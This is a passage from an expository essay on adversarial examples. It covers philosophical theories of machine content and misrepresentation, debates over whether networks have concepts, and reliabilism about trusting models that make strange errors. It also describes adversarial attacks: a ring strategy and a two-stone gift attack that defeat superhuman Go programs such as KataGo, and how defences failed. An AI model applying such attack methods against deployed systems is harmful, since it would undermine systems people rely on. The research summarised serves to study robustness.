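The name people give a picture can differ from what it depicts. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, notes that a person's concept of an apple may still refer to apples even if the person sometimes applies it to wax fruit. If most people call a photograph of a wax apple "apple", a classifier that answers "wax" is right about the object but makes an error if the standard is what people say.

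Elsayed and colleagues point out that if disagreement with people defined adversarial examples, nobody could make one for people. A standard based on human answers must also specify which people and how long they look. Participants who saw a perturbed image of a cat for a fraction of a second sometimes answered "dog", and if their answers set the standard, a network that answered "dog" would be right. Researchers prefer the answers of people with plenty of time because those answers are better evidence of what was in front of the camera.

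For some labels, such as whether people find a picture cute, human judgment determines the correct answer. For "cat" and "dog", human judgment is only evidence, because the label can be checked against the animal itself.

### What the training data make probable

A network might seem right if it gives the most probable label for the pixel values, judging by its training photographs. Suppose 99.9% of cats and 0.1% of dogs have a visible cat shape, while 99.9% of dogs and 0.1% of cats have a faint pattern. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of each animal. If shape and pattern vary independently within each class, about five cats and five dogs should have both the cat shape and the dog pattern.

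On these figures, "cat" and "dog" are equally probable, but ten pictures are very little evidence. Shape and pattern may also be correlated. If dogs that look like cats usually lack the faint pattern, a picture with both the cat shape and the dog pattern is more likely to show a cat. An attack can also make a pattern stronger than it ever is in ordinary photographs, in which case the data may contain no comparable picture.

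Freiesleben argues that this is the usual situation. Training photographs of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest image that gets a different label is likely to be unlike anything in the training set, and the network has to extrapolate. The verdict was clearer for the invented measurements A and B because their definition fixed the probability of every combination, and no such formula exists for photographs.

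Whether a response counts as an error also depends on which pictures count as the data. Adversarial training adds perturbed pictures of cats with the label "cat", and after enough of them, the combination of a cat's shape and a dog's faint pattern clearly predicts "cat". The same answer to the same picture can therefore be reasonable given one training set and unreasonable given another.

### The disjunction problem

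These standards are all external to the network. A person who mistakes a fox for a cat is also wrong in a more direct way, because the belief itself is about a cat and there is no cat. Philosophers call this misrepresentation. To say whether a network can misrepresent a picture, we need a theory of the content of its internal states, meaning what those states are about.

The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains a problem with this theory that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made famous. If Joan sees a small fox and believes that it is a cat, the theory implies that her belief means "a cat or a small fox", since a fox can cause it. Her belief is then correct. The same reasoning makes every apparent mistake correct, because its cause becomes part of the content. Philosophers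 call this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it.

The perturbed cat raises the same problem. If both dogs and suitably perturbed cats activate the state behind the answer "dog", the theory implies that the state means "dog or suitably perturbed cat" and that the answer is therefore true. Ordinary errors raise the problem too. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one speaker considers a classifier that labels a raccoon a cat. People call this a mistake because they want the classifier to pick out real cats, but that does not show that the classifier is wrong "by its own lights".

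### Frogs, flies and dark specks

Many philosophers answer Fodor's problem by appealing to functions. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to, and a state might likewise have the function of indicating cats even when a fox sets it off. On most of these accounts, a state's function is what evolution or learning selected it for.

In the standard example, a frog darts out its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies but can also be pellets. Whether the frog misrepresents a pellet depends on what its visual state is about, and philosophers disagree about that.

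Ruth Millikan looks at how the animal uses the state. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors survive only when there was food in front of them. Millikan therefore concludes that the state means "frog food" and that the frog is wrong about the pellet.

Karen Neander bases the state's meaning on what the state can respond to. The frog's eyes and brain detect size, darkness and movement but not nutritional value, so evolution cannot have selected them for detecting nutrition. On this account the state means "something small, dark and moving", and the frog is right about the pellet. The frog would be wrong if brain damage made it snap at an experimenter's hand.

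Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but saw that the function can be ambiguous. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down to the oxygen-free mud they need to survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. If the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free mud, they have misled the bacteria, but if they have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked perfectly. Dretske later proposed that a creature's state is definitely about the more distant thing only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect it. A classifier whose weights are fixed after training would fail that test.

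### Whether training fixes "dog" or "what goes with the label 'dog'"

Some philosophers have applied such accounts to neural networks. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and argues that weights get their function from their role in reducing the loss. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise allows that an artificial system's states can acquire content as the system learns from feedback. These arguments make it plausible that a classifier's states represent something, but they don't establish what those states represent.

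An image classifier's loss measures how far its answers differ from the labels. Suppose 1% of the training pictures labelled "dog" really show wolves of one kind. A network that learns to call these wolves "dog" has a lower loss than one that calls them "wolf", so training favours the label even when it is wrong about the animal. This suggests that the state behind the answer "dog" means only "pattern that goes with the label 'dog'". The perturbed cat picture does contain such a pattern, so the state would not misrepresent the picture, even though the printed answer would still be wrong about the animal.

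Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similar conclusion about word embeddings, the lists of numbers with which language programs represent words. He argues that their descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which words appear. An embedding for "dog" would then be about the contexts of the word, not about animals. Photographs are more directly connected to the things they show, since light from a dog causes the pattern in the picture, whereas someone can write the word with no dog present.

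That connection may support the content "dog". Neander allows a state to be about a distant object if evolution favoured responding to the object's light only as a means of responding to the object itself. One could say that training favoured responding to the faint pattern as a means of responding to dogs. But the mislabelled wolves show that training rewards this response even when the pattern doesn't come from a dog. To call those labels mistakes, one has to appeal to what the people who collected them wanted.

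*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes that the parts of an AI system get their functions from what people design, deploy or use the system for, regardless of what its training rewarded and even if people don't understand the parts. Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture, and the paper argues that forming these plates was the minerals' function although no Roman knew of them. On this view, if people use a classifier to identify animals, the internal state that produces the label "dog" has the function of carrying information about dogs, so it misrepresents the cat in the perturbed image.

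This gives the verdict that the classifier's users would expect, but the verdict can change with the use. If a researcher used the same network to detect faint dog patterns, the same state in response to the same picture would be correct. It also doesn't give the network a standard of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory meant to explain where content ultimately comes from would be circular if it relied on functions that depend on people's intentions, because intentions already have content.

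According to Buckner, a state is about whatever the system will get better at tracking as it corrects its own failed predictions. In a comment on the LessWrong dialogue, a reader similarly suggests that taking a cow for a horse at night is a mistake if it leads to false expectations about what a torch would reveal. A robot that predicted the perturbed cat would bark could discover its mistake, but a simple image classifier can't, because it makes no predictions beyond the label.

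Facts about an ordinary classifier alone seem unlikely to settle whether its state means "dog". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing accounts cannot solve this kind of indeterminacy even for animals, and offers a new account. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which adapts some of these ideas to AI, also notes doubts that history and behaviour are enough to fix a definite content. But even without a solution, people who rely on a classifier can say that it was supposed to name the animal and failed.

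### What visual illusions have in common with the cat

Visual illusions show that a response can be easy to explain and still be wrong. In one well-known illusion, a drawing contains two patches of the same grey. One is drawn as a light tile in shadow and the other as a dark tile in full light, and people see the first as lighter.

In a real room, viewers who saw the two tiles as different shades would be right. A tile in shadow that receives 40 units of light and reflects 60% of it sends 24 units to the eye. A tile in full light that receives 100 units and reflects 24% also sends 24. The visual system allows for the shadow and so usually judges the surfaces correctly. But the same process gives a false answer if someone asks about the ink on the page.

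A network that relies on faint patterns may be using a process that works for nearly all ordinary photographs. This makes the answer "dog" understandable but does not make it correct. Buckner classes perceptual illusions as artefacts, along with lens flares and the Doppler effect.

*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) objects that illusions are very different from adversarial examples, because fooling human vision takes effort and special skill while fooling a network is comparatively easy, and because people are much better at recognising objects under changed conditions. Part of the difference in effort may come from access, since many attacks use the network's weights and nobody has the equivalent for a brain. The objection is still a good reason not to treat illusions and adversarial examples as equally serious weaknesses. It does not affect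 the narrower point that a process that usually works can produce errors, whether they are rare or easy to cause.

People can also measure the two patches and accept that they match, even though they still look different. A standard classifier has no separate check that could override its output.

### Whether an artificial image shows anything

In the earlier version of his argument about artefacts, Buckner thinks that there is usually "no ground truth" about what adversarial examples really depict, because they are usually artificial. He compares them to an artificial picture modelled on the photograph of the dress that some people saw as blue and others as gold. Anyone unsure about the original photograph could look at the dress itself, but the artificial picture doesn't show a real dress. Buckner adds that adversarial examples have no purpose except to make people and networks disagree,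 which leaves little basis for deciding who is right.

This point is strong for the nonsense images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, since no camera recorded them and nobody meant them as pictures of anything. By Freiesleben's definition, an image without a correct label cannot be an adversarial example, because no answer to it counts as a misclassification. But a label can still be wrong when no label is correct. A square of static does not show an armadillo, so "armadillo" is a false claim about what is there, as "bagel" was for the yellow-orange blob.

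An artificial image can still depict something. An architect's computer drawing may show a particular house before anyone has built it, because the architect intends it to. The nonsense images did not come from any object, and nobody intended them to show one.

A perturbed photograph of a cat still depicts the cat, because light from the animal reached the camera and the perturbation changes the record of that light only slightly. Saving a photograph as a JPEG often changes pixel values by more than the perturbation of the panda image did, and people still take the compressed picture to show a panda. Elsayed and colleagues are right that the altered values no longer record a scene exactly, but a picture doesn't have to be an exact record to depict a cat.

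Other people's purposes still matter when an attacker has a different one. A driver approaching a stop sign covered in stickers needs to know whether to stop, and stopping is still required.

With larger changes, there may be no definite answer about what a picture shows. If someone turns a photograph of a cat into a photograph of a dog in 100 equal steps, the first few pictures show a cat and the last few show a dog, but some in the middle may not clearly show either. The invisible perturbations that started the debate change a photograph so little that there is no doubt about which animal it shows.

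## What vulnerability shows about machine concepts and intelligence

A network makes a mistake when it labels a perturbed photograph of a panda "gibbon," but researchers disagree about what the mistake shows about the network. Goodfellow and colleagues thought such networks had never learned the concepts behind their labels. A fuller version of this argument has four steps.

1. Networks give plainly wrong answers to pictures that people recognise easily.
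2. People who have the relevant concepts would not make these mistakes in the same conditions.
3. A system that makes them therefore lacks the concepts, and has not merely failed to apply them.
4. Without concepts there is no understanding, so good results on ordinary pictures are not a sign of intelligence.

The philosopher Florian Boge, in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (2024), accepts something like the first three steps but resists the fourth, because networks contain structures that function like concepts on many tasks. Freiesleben, in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), considers the third step the weak one, since a network may have human concepts alongside others. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that many comparisons between people and machines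 fail to establish the second and third steps. Buckner, in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), also questions the first step, because the answers may not be mistakes.

### Functional concept proxies

Boge uses modest criteria for having a concept, because strict ones would exclude networks by definition. One criterion comes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. She imagines a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to combine ideas of particular animals with ideas of what those animals can be.

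The psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied a parrot, Alex, who could answer questions about whether two objects were the same or different in colour or shape, even when the objects were new. From this work, the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels conclude that an animal can have a concept only if it has a small network of related concepts. On their view, an animal with the concept of red must also have the concept of a contrasting colour and of at least two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. Boge therefore treats concepts as representations that stay fairly stable, change with experience, connect with one another and explain what their owner can do.

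A proxy stands in for something in some situations but not in all. For example, a colleague can vote for you at a meeting without taking over the rest of your job. Boge calls a structure a functional concept proxy for a set of tasks T if it plays the same causal role as a concept in every task in T, but fails to in at least one task outside T. This definition is broad enough that Boge allows that an automatic door presumably has a proxy for "person", because engineers built one in. Deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves.

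One of Boge's examples is SciNet, a network that learned to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions. One of its three central units came to track how strongly friction damps the swing, and another tracked the strength of the restoring force, although nobody had supplied either quantity. The third unit stayed almost inactive. The two active units functioned as physical concepts in this task, but Boge doubts that they are concepts, because they probably lack links to related concepts.

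Boge also thinks that networks make links no concept would have. Bau and colleagues found that switching off certain units in picture-generating networks removed the trees from a scene. Other units produced greyish-violet smudges. If a network connects smudges with bedrooms just as it connects beds with bedrooms, Boge argues, it is doubtful that anything means "bed" to it. This inference seems weak, because the smudges could be a by-product of how the network builds a picture, like the checkerboard patterns of early generators. Switching off the units responsible improved the pictures, which suggests that the network didn't need the smudges to draw beds.

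### The police officer and the alien concepts

Boge considers it "quite a stretch" to say that networks have concepts, but alien ones. On this view, the perturbed panda really falls under the network's concept of a gibbon, which differs from ours. In Boge's comparison, a convicted criminal on the run gets past a police check by putting on a tiny bit of make-up, because the officer has never seen him in person. Nobody would explain this by saying that the officer has alien concepts; people would sooner suspect a sudden illness.

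Boge makes the same point with an imagined version of Alex. This Alex has seen only perfect circles but recognises a yellow ellipse as round. If someone slightly changes the ellipse's proportions and darkens its colour, Alex no longer recognises it as round. Boge would conclude that Alex had only learned to group certain combinations of shape and colour, and had no concept of roundness of any kind.

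Some experiments support this description of networks. Networks trained against one kind of attack often fail against another, such as simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow hides more of the object but doesn't always cause more errors. A network can also correctly label a picture unlike those it trained on, then mislabel it after a small shift and rescaling of the pixel values.

But the police officer comparison assumes that the change is as small for the network as for people. The change that reversed the invented measurement B, for example, was small only by the attacker's measure. A closer comparison might be a bird that tells two feathers apart by their ultraviolet colour. A thin coat of clear sunscreen on one feather would change its appearance little for a person but a lot for the bird, and nobody would think the bird was ill. This reply applies only where the network responds to a real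 pattern, and it does not answer Boge's point about missing links between concepts.

### Human and non-human concepts in one network

On Freiesleben's less demanding account, someone who has learned a concept can decide fairly competently what it applies to and can do the tasks it makes possible. Learning comes in degrees, so a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. A concept counts as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

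A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use the shape of the object, the presence of shoelaces, a fine texture typical of sweaters, or an incidental feature of the photographs, such as the background. People use the shape and the shoelaces but not the texture. Freiesleben thinks networks may use all four. Engineers routinely reuse parts of a trained network for a new task, which would not work if the network had learned only incidental features of its first dataset.

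A method that tests for chosen concepts showed that one classifier used the colour red to recognise fire engines and that another associated aprons with women. But if basketballs are the only orange things in the test pictures, this method cannot distinguish "basketball" from "orange". It also cannot discover non-human concepts, because someone has to supply examples of each concept first.

According to Freiesleben, adversarial examples show that networks often fail to learn which features matter most. Even if some texture in the panda picture is typical of gibbons, the animal's shape should outweigh it. A network could therefore have something like the human concept of a panda and still label the picture "gibbon", because it gives too much weight to something else it has learned.

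This disagreement is partly about the word "concept". The child's knowledge of addition also fits Boge's definition of a proxy, since it works for some sums and not for others. To distinguish a proxy from a half-learned concept, Boge has to look at how the learner fails and whether it can correct the failure using other things it knows.

### Performance and competence

Firestone borrows the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is how it behaves when using that knowledge. For example, English speakers who know the grammar still get lost in a sentence with many nested clauses because their memory is limited.

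Psychologists design tests to get around such limits. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Such tests can also confirm that a difference in ability is real. Chimpanzees may lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak.

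Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines similarly fair. Researchers can give machines human limits, as Elsayed and colleagues did by blurring the networks' input, or give people a machine's limits, as Zhou and Firestone did with fixed lists of labels. They can also give people and machines each a version of the task that suits them. In one study, people could recognise objects from small patches of a picture, but their accuracy collapsed when the patches shrank below a critical size. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, which suggested a basic difference in how they recognise things, but the researchers had chosen the patches for people. When another team chose patches for networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed too.

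Some differences remain after such corrections. Nine convolutional networks learned to identify whether one shape was inside another, but they did little or no better than chance at identifying whether two shapes were the same. People did better, and limits on eyesight could not explain the gap. People and networks also had the same two answers to choose from. Firestone concludes that the gap is real, at least for certain network designs.

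The distinction is harder to apply to the panda. Many networks label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture "elephant". After training on pictures in which texture did not indicate the class, networks labelled such pictures by shape. Firestone interprets this as evidence that the networks could have used shape all along but had no need to. But the babies knew about gravity before the test, whereas the networks needed new training. The experiment shows that networks of this kind can learn to rely on shape, but not that the original ones could already do so. Success after adversarial training has the same limitation.

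### Standards that people would fail

Buckner argues that researchers often compare machines with an exaggerated picture of human ability, a bias he calls anthropofabulation. This bias has distorted research on animals. In some experiments, researchers tested children on the lap of someone they knew and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas, then treated the results as a fair comparison of the two species' minds.

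Buckner thinks critics of deep learning make a similar mistake when they object that a network needs millions of pictures while a child can learn from one toy. A child who plays with a toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain replays the experience during sleep. Buckner estimates that the toy may supply tens of thousands of training examples.

Networks must choose from a fixed list of labels, which already makes comparing them with humans on adversarial examples unfair. Buckner adds that even children and adult chimpanzees find it hard to distinguish what a thing resembles from what it is, and nobody trained these networks to do so. He also questions whether the networks' answers are mistakes, since Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that non-robust features predict the class of new photographs. He argues that detecting such features should not count against a network's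 intelligence, just as seeing what others missed in equations should not count against Einstein's.

That comparison covers only half of what the network does. Detecting a faint pattern may be a strength, but giving it more weight than the visible panda is not. Buckner argues only that adversarial examples do not show that networks' intelligence is fake. He does not claim to have shown that networks are intelligent.

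Boge replies to Buckner, and to Zhou and Firestone, that the images people can decipher are a selected subset of adversarial examples, those that still roughly match what people recognise. This subset cannot account for the other ways perturbations mislead networks. Experiments by Dujmović and colleagues support this, because people's success varied greatly with the choice of images. But adversarial examples are themselves a selected subset of pictures, which attackers choose because the network gets them wrong. So they are no better a guide than the decipherable images to how often people and networks respond to the same things.

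### Go, where the rules settle who has won

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board wins. The rules determine the result, so nobody needs human labels to tell whether a program has blundered.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The team trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights.

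Wang and colleagues' first adversary led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. Human players would normally agree to remove the adversary's stranded stones before counting, so this defeat depended on the choice of rules. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack and trained a second adversary. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a severe loss under any rules. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

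| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games the second adversary won |
|---|---|
| None (network only) | 100% of 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% of 50 |
| 10 million | 72% of 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. When it searches 10 million, a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

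The adversary is a poor player and loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned its strategy from records of its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the ring strategy also works against other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt. People can understand and copy this strategy, unlike the panda's perturbation.

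### How later defences fared

KataGo's developer changed its training so that a small share of games started from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked the resulting versions of KataGo. They also built their own defence, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues, and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

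| Defence | New attack | Attacker's wins | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, May 2023 version | Ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 version | Ring | 65% | 4,096 |
| The same, December 2023 version | Gift of two stones | 91% | 512 |
| The same, May 2024 version | Ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
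| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |

The defended programs did well against the attacks they had trained on, but new adversaries beat them. The adversary that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the program it beat. Most of the successful attacks still used rings. They differed in the size of the ring or the stones inside it, which hardly matters to a human defender. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing.

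Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network. It was vulnerable to ring attacks too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. They suspect the training method instead. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and a weakness that neither side exploits never makes it lose a game.

### Skill that is high on average and absent in places

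Average results can hide a serious gap. Suppose rings arise in one ordinary game in 10,000 and the program loses every such game. Its ordinary win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, but an opponent who can create a ring in nine games out of ten will beat it at least that often.

Firestone's distinction helps identify what KataGo lacks. If KataGo only needed more time, more search should fix the problem. More search does reduce its losses, but the adversary still won most games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which suggests missing knowledge. Tseng and colleagues describe this as a failure to represent ring shapes. That may go too far, because Wang and colleagues found that parts of one layer in KataGo's network responded quite differently when a single stone broke the ring. The network may represent the ring but estimate its safety incorrectly.

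A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* considers whether KataGo has almost the right concepts, with one or two faults that further training could remove, or misjudges so many kinds of position that attackers will always find another. The results of Tseng and colleagues fall somewhere between the two, since repeated defences failed, but mostly against variations of one strategy.

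Boge's term fits KataGo well. Its way of judging whether a group is safe functions like a human player's concept in nearly every game but fails on ring-shaped groups. KataGo differs most clearly from people in how it corrects the mistake. Novices can easily learn to defend against the ring from an explanation, while KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to variants. But this difference gives little support to the fourth step of the argument, because KataGo is skilled enough at Go to beat professionals, while the adversary that beats it has very little skill.

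### Proving theorems and misreading pictures

AI systems now solve mathematical problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. It would be strange to conclude that such a system had no intelligence at all because it misread a perturbed photograph. A proof's correctness does not depend on agreement with human labels, and a computer can check each step.

However, a proof would not show that the system was reliable in other ways, because a mathematician needs only one success among many attempts, while an attacker needs only one failure. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in 1% of independent attempts. In 1,000 attempts, it has a 99.996% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one, and a proof checker can discard the failures. Now suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of the altered versions of a photograph. An attacker who tries 1,000 independent versions has the same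 99.996% chance of finding at least one that the classifier gets wrong.

Boge's argument, which he limits to the networks of the time, is also harder to apply to systems with several abilities. He mainly objected that those networks were trained for a single objective and lacked links between concepts. He expected that systems that handle several kinds of input, such as text and pictures, would make it "a lot more defensible" to say that networks have concepts. A system that can recognise a panda, describe its diet and compare it with other bears has more of these links than a classifier with 1,000 labels. Proofs and conversations do not test whether its concept of a panda is also stable.

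### Learning a different category from the intended one

Excellent results may not reveal which category a system has learned. Zack M. Davis, in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, worries that a network trained to recognise birds may have learned "a squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds and excludes many obvious birds. This would matter even if nobody attacked the network, because its makers would be wrong about what they had built.

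Davis describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which the intended category was perfectly clear. Each point lay on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. After training on a million points, a network identified the correct sphere for all of 10 million more. But the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong, which ran inside the inner sphere in some directions and outside the outer sphere in others.

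An invented example with 500 dimensions shows how this is possible. The network calculates α₁x₁² + α₂x₂² + … + α₅₀₀x₅₀₀² from a point's coordinates and classifies the point as "inner" if the total is below 1. Half the weights α are 0.4 and half are 1.2.

1. On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates add up to 1. At a random point no single coordinate dominates, so the total is close to the average weight, 0.8, and the network correctly answers "inner".
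2. On the outer sphere, the squares add up to 1.69. The total is close to 1.69 × 0.8, or about 1.35, and the network correctly answers "outer".
3. At an inner point exactly along an axis with weight 1.2, the total is 1.2, and the network wrongly answers "outer".
4. At an outer point exactly along an axis with weight 0.4, the total is about 0.68, and the network wrongly answers "inner".

The boundary is wrong along every axis, but random tests would almost never reveal this because typical totals are about eight standard deviations from 1. The network needs only the right average to pass these tests, whereas a person might soon notice that every point is either 1 or 1.3 from the centre.

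Davis thinks such differences become dangerous when a powerful AI system searches for whatever scores highest by a learned standard. A function that scores actions correctly on nearly all natural inputs may fail on the unusual ones that an enormous search finds, because the search favours anything the function overrates. In 2018, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that more computing power alone would not remove these "squiggles". Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thought adversarial training would probably work with a large enough network and enough data.

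Davis cautiously leans towards Christiano's view. An attack could fool one adversarially trained digit classifier only by making changes that people could read, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to turn it into a 4. The finding by Gaziv and colleagues about robust networks and people also supports this view, since random changes of the same size did not affect people's answers. These networks' categories therefore seem closer to human ones, at least near ordinary pictures.

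The Go results are less encouraging. Researchers usually train image classifiers against changes up to a fixed size, but a Go opponent may play any legal move, and no training run can include every possible position. A learned category can match the intended one on examples like those in its training data and still differ from it elsewhere.

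## Whether to rely on judgments that can fail strangely

If a system's categories can differ from the intended ones on inputs that tests rarely include, its users have to decide how much to trust its answers. The obvious guide is how often it has been right. A model that has been right 99% of the time seems to deserve more trust than a person who has been right 95% of the time, and a leading theory of justified belief supports this. Some philosophers think rare but bizarre errors are a reason to reject that theory, or at least to add to it.

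### Reliabilism

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the view its best-known form in 1979. Good eyesight, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs, while wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to false ones. Goldman proposed that this difference makes beliefs justified or unjustified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), well over 50% of the beliefs a reliable process produces must be true, but not necessarily 100%. The exact figure is vague because the ordinary idea of justification is vague too.

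In the simplest version of the theory, believers don't need to know how the process works, or even that it is reliable. This suits neural networks, whose calculations nobody can check step by step, but it also leads to a well-known objection from Laurence BonJour. He imagined a clairvoyant named Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power to sense where the president is, but no evidence that he has it. When this power leads Norman to believe that the president is in New York, BonJour thought, his belief is unjustified even though the process behind it is reliable.

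A hospital that has tested a model is better off than Norman, because it has evidence of the model's reliability. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain what such a test can guarantee. Suppose the developers draw n test cases at random from the same source as future cases, and don't use them to choose the model. Then, by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the test score differs from the true accuracy by t or more is at most 2 × exp(−2nt²). For 1,000 cases and a difference of 5 percentage points, this bound is about 1.3%. The guarantee does not extend to cases from another source, and it doesn't limit what kinds of errors the model makes.

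### Roger and the hippopotamus

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilism is the wrong theory for neural networks. He imagined a man called Roger who looks at photographs and says whether they show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but he occasionally says that a clear photograph of a cube shows a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought these errors would make people doubt Roger's other answers, even though they barely change his accuracy. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) quotes him as saying that success "needs to be balanced with the severity of the errors".

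Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), whose paper HLRS discusses, apply this argument to medicine. They define a strange error by two conditions:

1. It results from a change to the input that people do not notice or think irrelevant to the task.
2. People who knew the correct answer would find the error radically wrong.

Labeling the perturbed panda a "gibbon" meets both conditions. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also count errors on the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A as strange, because a strange error can occur without anyone causing it on purpose.

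They think a program can make radical errors only if it chooses from a long list of possible answers. A program that only reports whether a disease is present has little opportunity to make them, while one that chooses among hundreds of neurological diseases might diagnose a brain tumour as meningitis. But the length of the list seems less important than how obvious the evidence is. If a program with only two answers called a scan healthy when it showed a tumour the size of a plum, most doctors would consider that a radical error.

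Suppose an oncologist judges that a patient can have chemotherapy, and a model with the same data judges that she can't. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 earlier cases and the model in 990. If only the share of correct answers matters, the model's judgment is better justified. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that people can compare two doctors by their scores because they already know what kinds of mistakes people make. They don't know this about models, so a model's score leaves out something they need to consider. *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (Journal for the History of Knowledge, 2026) describes how error rates have become a standard way to compare the abilities of people and models. The omission is easy to overlook when people rely on that comparison.

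### Putting a cost on errors

We assume that an ordinary error does one unit of harm, and that three of the model's ten errors are strange and do 20 units each.

| | Doctor | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 950 | 990 |
| Ordinary errors | 50 | 7 |
| Strange errors | 0 | 3 |
| Total cost | 50 × 1 = 50 | 7 × 1 + 3 × 20 = 67 |

The model makes a fifth as many errors as the doctor but does more harm in total. This result depends on how much harm each error is assumed to do. The totals would be equal if a strange error did about 14.3 units of harm instead of 20. If just one of the doctor's errors also did 20 units, the doctor's total would rise to 69.

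The calculation does not refute reliabilism, because reliabilism is a theory about which beliefs are justified, and the model's answers are still true more often than the doctor's. How serious an error would be affects what people should do with a belief, even when the error would be an ordinary one. Someone who is 99% sure that a mushroom is edible may be justified in believing it and still be wise not to eat it. Users of a model can likewise weight its errors by how serious they are. Grote and colleagues note that the acceptable loss of accuracy under new conditions also depends on how serious the errors are.

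Weighting errors by the harm they do doesn't fully answer Humphreys, because a strange error, such as calling a cube a hippopotamus, may harm nobody. Missing a faint tumour is an ordinary mistake, but it can kill. Roger's answer is troubling because it suggests he has been relying on something other than the cube's shape. A good record supports predictions only about similar cases, and people don't know which cases are similar if they don't know what Roger relies on.

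Strange errors are also too rare to measure well. If three turn up in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. Even if the rate of seven ordinary errors per 1,000 and all the costs are exactly right, the model's expected cost per 1,000 cases could be anywhere from 19 to 182.

### Choosing which cases to count

Reliabilists can accept these points, because their theory does not require using the overall score. We can describe the process behind a belief in many ways. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, gives the example of seeing a dog through a window. We could call the process vision, vision of a dog, or vision of an animal in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. These processes may differ in reliability, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality problem.

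The model is right in 99% of cases and the oncologist in 95%, but they disagree about this patient. If their errors are independent, the model is right and the oncologist wrong in 0.99 × 0.05 = 4.95% of cases, while the oncologist is right and the model wrong in 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.95%. The model is therefore right only about 84% of the time when they disagree.

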